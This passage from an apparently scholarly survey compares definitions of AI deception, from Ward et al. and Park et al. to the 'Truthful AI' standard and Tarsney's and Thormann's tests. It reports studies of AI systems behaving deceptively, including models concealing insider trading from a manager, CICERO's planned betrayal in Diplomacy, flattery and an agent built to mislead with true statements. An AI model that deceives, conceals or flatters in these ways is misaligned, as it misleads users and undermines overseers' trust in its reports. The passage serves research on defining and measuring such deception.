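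Observers can usually assume that an animal has some basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. In plain conversation, there is also little difference between what a model says and what it does, so when two of its statements conflict, it isn't clear which one shows its belief. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act through software tools. A tool call is a decision that observers can compare with what the model says.

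### Gemma, Qwen and the insider trade

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran experiments that bear more directly on intention. He begins with a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals, but it isn't trying to mislead anyone. He then names four mistakes that researchers can make about language models:

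| Mistake | What the researcher wrongly infers |
|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | A model that later reports a choice or reason had it all along |
| Selection misattribution | A model preferred the false answer it gave, when random sampling picked it |
| Utility misattribution | A model preferred a falsehood because misleading someone was useful |
| Emergence misattribution | A model came up with a deceptive strategy that its prompt or training supplied |

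He tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, because he could read the probability they gave each answer before sampling. In one experiment he told them to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. Every run had reached an identical state before he asked, so that state could not have contained a particular choice. When he wrote a secret choice into the context instead, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. A model's answer about what it believed earlier is therefore weak evidence of what it believed then.

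His main scenario casts the model as Alpha, a trading system that has bought shares after a confidential tip about a merger. A manager, Amy, asks whether Alpha had inside information. In some versions she has already seen the tip, and in others she doesn't know about it. When no money depended on the answer, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher if Amy didn't know about the tip than if she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

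This is the best evidence here for attributing an intention, because it suggests that the models conceal partly because concealment can work. The experiment makes it certain that Amy knows, whereas the behavioural test would make it certain that she stays ignorant, but the two will often agree. For example, if T were certain to attack, the cautious S of the war game would earn 0.9 from always defending and 1.0 from honesty, so it would switch to honesty, while the stubborn S would keep defending. A follow-up experiment came closer to the behavioural test by including a version in which Amy will never read the report, but it didn't establish that her beliefs explain the effect.

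The wording of the question also had a large effect, which the averages hide. When "yes" was the honest answer, Amy's ignorance raised concealment by 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. Reversing the question so that "no" was honest cut those increases to 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen. An agent with a settled aim of keeping Amy ignorant shouldn't be much affected by how she words the question. Amy also exists only in the prompt, so nobody in the experiment acquires a false belief. The result can therefore support the claim that a model meets the intention condition, but not the claim that it deceived anyone.

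The evidence about the models' goals is worse for the definition. Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximizing returns, and varied whether concealment would protect the gains or lose them. A profit-seeker should conceal more in the first case and less in the second. On the positively worded questions, the objective raised Gemma's concealment by 12 points in the first case and 3 in the second, and Qwen's by 9 and 4. The objective never reduced concealment, even when concealment would lose the gains, so profit looks like the wrong utility to attribute to Alpha.

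Shkolnikov calls this comparison exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below his standard, so the models might have wanted profit and misunderstood how to get it. Either way, a modeller who copied the utility from the prompt into a causal game could easily reach the wrong verdict. Asking the model what it wants may not help either. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes experiments in which models varied the quality of their work when urged to try harder or told to play a role, but not when better work would lead to outcomes they had said they preferred.

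### Goals that come from the prompt

In a last experiment, which he had not preregistered, Shkolnikov compared two prompts. One gave Alpha the objective of protecting its gains and explained that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. The other also gave it a tactic, which was to tell Amy that the trade came from public analysis and not mention the source. Adding the tactic raised concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, and he cut off their reasoning before it revealed the answer, the tactic still raised concealment by 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

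A robustly optimal agent that wanted to protect its gains shouldn't need to be told the tactic, because it could work out that concealment would help. So these models either weren't very good at pursuing the stated objective or were largely pursuing something else, such as following the prompt. The first possibility weakens the assumption that links behavioural intention to utility-based intention. The second again means that the modeller has written down the wrong utility.

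Ward et al.'s definition does not depend on whether a model's goal came from a prompt, because a utility variable in a causal game does not specify where the goal came from. If a general orders S to keep T from attacking, and S bluffs to do so, S deceives T just as it would have on its own initiative. Shkolnikov says that none of his experiments shows a deceptive objective belonging to the model itself, since the prompt or the training data could have supplied it. That matters for predicting whether a model will keep deceiving people under other prompts, but his own definition of deceit also allows the objective to come from outside the model.

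The case is different when the prompt supplies the *tactic*. Shkolnikov imagines someone who reads out a misleading script because he was told to. If he cares only about reading it correctly, the listener's decision doesn't affect his utility, so under the definition he is no more a deceiver than the stubborn S, though the person who wrote the script may well be one. The prompt that produced the most concealment in Shkolnikov's experiment supplied the tactic, so concealment under that prompt is the weakest evidence that the model intended anything about Amy. To apply the definition there, a modeller should include whoever wrote the prompt as another agent.

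## How does it differ from behavioural definitions and from standards of truthfulness?

To decide whether Alpha deceives Amy under Ward et al.'s definition, a researcher needs a causal model, a utility and evidence of what Alpha would do if her ignorance were guaranteed. Other definitions need much less. Some depend only on what a system does and what people come to believe as a result, and others only on whether its statements are true.

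### False beliefs in pursuit of something else

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in pursuit of an outcome other than the truth. One of its examples is CICERO, Meta's AI system for the board game Diplomacy, in which players make and break alliances. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England to help if anyone invaded there, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they were ready to attack. CICERO had planned the invasion before it made the promise, so it didn't just change its plans afterwards.

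Park and colleagues' definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or goals, because people disagree about whether AI systems have any. They think that what matters for managing risk is whether a system shows regular patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. They say that false beliefs are easy to observe, and that society should respond to them without waiting for philosophers to settle the debate.

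In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that AI systems may have beliefs and goals. They rely on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. On one version, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. CICERO once told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, when its infrastructure had actually been down for ten minutes. The goal of winning the game by building trust helps to explain this remark, and many functionalists would treat that as evidence that CICERO has the goal. Park and colleagues grant that representationalists would want more evidence.

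The word "systematic" separates deception from accidents, but it is vague. In a later version of *AI Deception*, published in the journal *Patterns*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) concede that the word is subjective and that they use the definition more as a guide than as a consistent standard. Ward et al.'s definition doesn't have this problem, since it can apply to a single move in a single setting.

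The phrase "in pursuit of" is more of a problem because it seems to reintroduce goals. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, says that the definition arguably attributes intentions to AI systems, though he notes that its proponents don't insist on taking this literally. Whether the definition implies goals depends largely on its wording, which varies. Park and colleagues describe the false beliefs in one place as a *means* to the other outcome, but elsewhere say only that the pattern *results* from optimizing for something other than truth.

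The stubborn S in the war game shows why the difference matters. T misjudges S's strength because S pursues something other than truth, but the mistake isn't a means to anything S wants. An observer still needs Ward et al.'s intention test to discover this. The weaker wording avoids the test, but it counts S as deceptive even when S holds its fort out of pride.

Park and colleagues need the weaker wording for some of their own examples. They count language models as deceptive when the models repeat common misconceptions, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles can lead to arthritis, because the models are imitating human text instead of pursuing the truth. But a model imitates the text equally well whether or not anyone believes the misconception.

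### Signals that benefit the sender

Another option is to replace intention with benefit. Tarsney discusses a 2021 definition that Kenton and colleagues adapted from research on animal communication. Under this definition, a signaller deceives a receiver if the receiver registers a signal and responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant X, but X is false. In the war game, holding off is the right response to a strong S. The cautious S benefits when T holds off even though S is weak, so it deceives T. The stubborn S doesn't deceive T, because it gains nothing from T's response.

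It is less clear what benefits a language model. Kenton and colleagues suggest using its training objective, or an objective inferred from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney finds the first too narrow and thinks the second brings back most of the difficulty of attributing preferences. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) uses the instructions in the prompt instead. It counts a model's output as deceptive if the output contradicts something the model could know from its training data or context, and if a credulous, rational reader who acted on it would help the model fulfil its instructions. Shkolnikov's experiments are a reason for caution about relying on instructions, since Alpha's stated objective was a poor predictor of when the models concealed the tip.

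### Judging statements instead of minds

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, propose a standard that ignores the speaker's aims. They distinguish truthfulness, which is saying only what is true, from honesty, which is saying only what one believes. An honest system is sure to be truthful only if its beliefs are also true:

$$\text{states}(p) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(p) \Rightarrow \text{true}(p)$$

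The first arrow is honesty. The second is what they call being undeluded.

No system can avoid every falsehood, so *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that AI systems of the day should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Suppose an AI that sells hats says its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. Evaluators would first judge how likely the claim is to be false. They could then compare it with what similar AI systems say about the same hats. If nearly all of them give a more accurate answer or say they don't know, the claim is negligent. Evaluators shouldn't make allowances for the particular system's weaknesses, because that would give companies a reason to deploy systems that seem weak.

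Evans and colleagues have several reasons for judging an AI system's statements instead of its beliefs. Nobody is sure what AI systems believe, and a developer who wanted a system to lie could make its beliefs hard to interpret. A company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who believes what she says, and a network of AI systems might do the same. They also worry about "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for honesty and for stating some falsehood, the system can get both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

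Ward et al.'s notion of belief closes part of this loophole. A system that would assert the falsehood whatever it observed doesn't count as believing it, so it could still be a deceiver. But a system that would drop the claim if it observed that the claim was false does count as believing it, and so doesn't count as a deceiver.

Evans and colleagues also define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. This definition is close to Ward et al.'s conditions. They suggest testing for such a lie by asking whether, in similar situations, the statement would change with what benefits the speaker but hardly at all with the facts. By that test the ferry clerk is probably lying, even though he believes what he says.

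The negligent-falsehood standard permits true statements that mislead. To deal with these, Evans and colleagues propose "truthfulness amplification", asking the system follow-up questions. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would change her mind, or whether a particular firm of auditors would call the conversation misleading. If the firm had a public record of such judgements, a wrong answer from the system about the firm's view could itself be a negligent falsehood.

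Tarsney thinks this is useful but not enough, and notes that its proponents don't claim it is. People who receive advertisements or political messages often can't ask questions. Those who can might not ask the right ones, especially if the system has won their trust. A capable system could also answer misleadingly without stating a negligent falsehood.

Under his own test, a statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think. Suppose she thinks a car is 60% likely to be the safest in its class, and would say 70% under those conditions. An advertisement that raises her estimate to 90% is deceptive even if every word is true, because she is now 20 points off instead of 10.

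Tarsney makes the conditions only semi-ideal so that researchers could approximate them and see what people conclude, without having to decide what people *ought* to conclude. He wants to avoid a standard that would let an AI hide evidence of vaccine side effects because hiding it leads people to the justified belief that vaccines are safe. He estimates that testing even one model this way would take thousands of hours of human work, so he suggests training other AI systems to flag misleading statements and add context.

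If we extend the test from statements to moves, it gives a different result from Ward et al.'s definition in the war game. S's type is private, so all the public information wouldn't change T's estimate. S's move doesn't change it either, so by this test S hasn't deceived T. That fits the suspicion that T was never really fooled. But the test seems poorly suited to lies about private facts, since England couldn't have learned what CICERO was planning from any amount of public information.

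### Six cases

The table compares Ward et al.'s definition, Park and colleagues' behavioural definition, the negligent-falsehood standard and Tarsney's semi-ideal test. Some of the verdicts are published. Park and colleagues count bluffs, repeated misconceptions and flattery as deception, but treat confabulation as separate. Starace and colleagues say that hallucinations don't count as deception under Ward et al.'s definition. Most of the other verdicts come from applying the definitions to the cases.

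| Case | Ward et al. | Behavioural definition | Negligent falsehood | Semi-ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bluff that works: a weak, cautious S defends | Yes: S defends to prevent an attack, and T wrongly treats it as strong | Yes, if S does it regularly | No: S states nothing | No: T's estimate doesn't move |
| A lie nobody believes | No: nobody has a false belief | No: nobody has a false belief | Yes, if AI systems of the day should have recognised it as false | No, unless such lies tend to convince people |
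| A hallucinated fact: a chatbot invents a court case and the user believes it | No, unless it did so to influence the user | No: it isn't part of a pattern of manipulation | Yes, if AI systems of the day should have known better | Yes: the user would reject it after checking |
| A popular misconception that a chatbot repeats | No, unless it did so to influence the user | Yes: the chatbot imitates text instead of pursuing truth | Yes, if AI systems of the day should have known better | Yes, if it strengthens the user's mistake |
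| Flattery learned from user approval: a chatbot praises a bad business plan | Yes, if it does so to win approval and would praise any plan | Yes: it pursues approval instead of truth | Only if the praise includes a claim that is clearly false | Yes, if the user would think less of the plan after research |
| A true but misleading statement: an advertisement mentions a car's safety award but not a rival's better one | Yes, if it aims at a sale and would imply the car is safest regardless | Yes, if it is part of a pattern | No: the statement is true | Yes, if buyers end up further from their informed view |

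Under Ward et al.'s definition, only the intention condition excludes the hallucination. A chatbot that would have cited the court case whether or not it existed doesn't count as believing in it, so it meets the condition on the deceiver's belief. If the chatbot learned to invent cases because users approve of confident answers, it might meet the intention condition too, and would then be hard to distinguish from the flatterer.

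Misleading but true statements are the clearest case against relying on truthfulness alone. Starace and colleagues describe an agent in a text-based role-playing game that infers what motivates a player and gives helpful-sounding advice that suits a different motivation. They report that 95.8% of its successful deceptions used misdirection (true statements and strategic framing) rather than fabrication. A check for false statements would have missed nearly all of them. The designers built this agent to deceive, and the players were other language models, so the figure doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots mislead people with the truth. The effect was also modest, at 7.3 percentage points across all types of player.

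Some misleading truths are fairly innocent. *Trilemma* (2026) studies how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and completing a task. In one of its examples, a model gives Alice true reasons for its choice of task but leaves out a personal one. Its written reasoning describes this as "selecting true facts". Many people would call it tact, and a definition broad enough to cover misleading advertisements may also cover tact.

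### Thormann's objection

Thormann argues in a 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, that behavioural definitions confuse deception with error. In one example, Mary thinks it is Tuesday because her phone shows the wrong date. John mocks her for it, so she shows him the phone, and he believes her. She has moved him away from what he would conclude with full information, and his false belief saves her from further mockery, but she has only made a mistake.

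Thormann uses this against Tarsney's definition and one by Leonard Dung, under which a system can deceive if it causes false beliefs because they serve its goals. Park and colleagues' definition has a similar problem. In another of Thormann's examples, a language model has wrongly learned from internet forums that a seahorse emoji exists. It tells a user so and links to a forum post as evidence, because users like sources. A model that did this with everyone who asked would be systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of approval, even though it would be passing on its own mistake.

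Ward et al.'s definition can be applied to both examples without examining internal states. If Mary had seen that it was Monday, she presumably wouldn't have insisted that it was Tuesday, so she believes what she tells John and isn't deceiving him. Similarly, if the model would drop its claim on seeing the official list of emoji, it believes the claim. If it would make the claim anyway, it is like the ferry clerk, and the definition could classify it as deceptive even if its internal states represent the emoji as real.

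Thormann also points out that skilled deception can look exactly like honesty. This is mainly a problem for detecting deception rather than defining it. On Tarsney's definition, a well-hidden deception is still deception, because the listener is misled. But a purely behavioural definition gives researchers no guidance on what to look for inside a model.

Thormann proposes defining strategic deception using generalised beliefs and desires. These are internal states whose function is to work together so that the system tends to bring about what it "desires" if what it "believes" is true. Each must also be able to vary without the other, and so change the system's behaviour. Even a thermostat has such states, because changing either its temperature reading or its target can change whether it turns the heating on. A strategic deceiver causes a listener to have a false belief, which the deceiver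 itself "believes" to be false. It does so because it "desires" the listener to have that belief and "believes" its behaviour will produce it.

This fixes two faults in Ward et al.'s conditions. The ferry clerk no longer counts as a deceiver, because he believes the ferry is safe. The umbrella seller who has no idea what the buyer thinks about the price no longer counts as one either, because she doesn't want him to believe anything about it.

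But Thormann's definition may exclude the bluffer. A simple policy of always defending needs no internal state that represents S as weak or represents what T thinks. Such a policy meets Ward et al.'s condition on S's belief but not Thormann's, which requires S to believe that it is *not* strong. Thormann would probably accept this result, since the definition deliberately excludes reflexes such as an opossum playing dead. Anyone who thinks a simple program can bluff will prefer Ward et al.'s definition.

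Researchers would also have to find these states. Thormann cites studies in which probes detect whether a language model represents a statement as true, and what it represents a story character as believing. In another study, models that had been lying on instruction gave honest answers when researchers replaced some of their activations with ones from honest runs. There isn't yet enough evidence that models produce falsehoods *because* they represent the listener as coming to believe them. Thormann suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model gets worse at deceiving. For now, acceptance is easier to test, at least in systems researchers can experiment on.

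### Which definition for which use?

Regulators could apply the negligent-falsehood standard to a published statement without examining the model that produced it. But some institution would have to decide which statements are likely to be false, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could take over that institution and use it for censorship or propaganda. For advertising and political messages, regulators would also need something like Tarsney's test, since the most effective ones may contain nothing false.

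Benchmarks have to score many transcripts, so a behavioural definition suits them if it allows for innocent mistakes. *AgentDecept* (2026) counts a message as deceptive if, judged against the record of what happened, it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome. It makes no claim about intent, and it doesn't count cases where the model relied on a corrupted tool result it had no reason to doubt. *DecepEval* (2026) comes closer to testing motives. It pairs a neutral version of each task with one that adds pressure, an incentive, an opportunity or a conflict. These additions increased deception across nine models, and ignorance alone wouldn't explain the increase, because the model knows no less in the second version.

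MASK, the 2025 benchmark that includes the secret-agent prompt, tests honesty separately from accuracy. The distinction is useful because a model that learns more facts can become more accurate without becoming more honest. But a test of honesty has to establish what the model believes, and Smith and colleagues' experiment with Gemini and Qwen suggests that a prompt can change a model's belief along with its answer.

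Training requires a score that developers can calculate for each conversation. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure how far a listener's beliefs are from the truth after each message, such as when a seller describes a house to a buyer. This measure matched human judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tested, and training with it reduced deception by 77.6% compared with other instruction-tuned models. The measure penalises honest mistakes as well as lies, but a developer may be happy to reduce both. A bigger concern is that a language model played the listener, and real people might be misled by different things.

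Ward et al.'s definition is most useful for assigning blame, because people usually blame a liar more than someone who made a mistake, and the difference depends on why the speaker spoke. But some blame doesn't require intention. Evans and colleagues would allow society to hold developers, or the people who instructed a system, responsible for its negligent falsehoods even if the system intended nothing.
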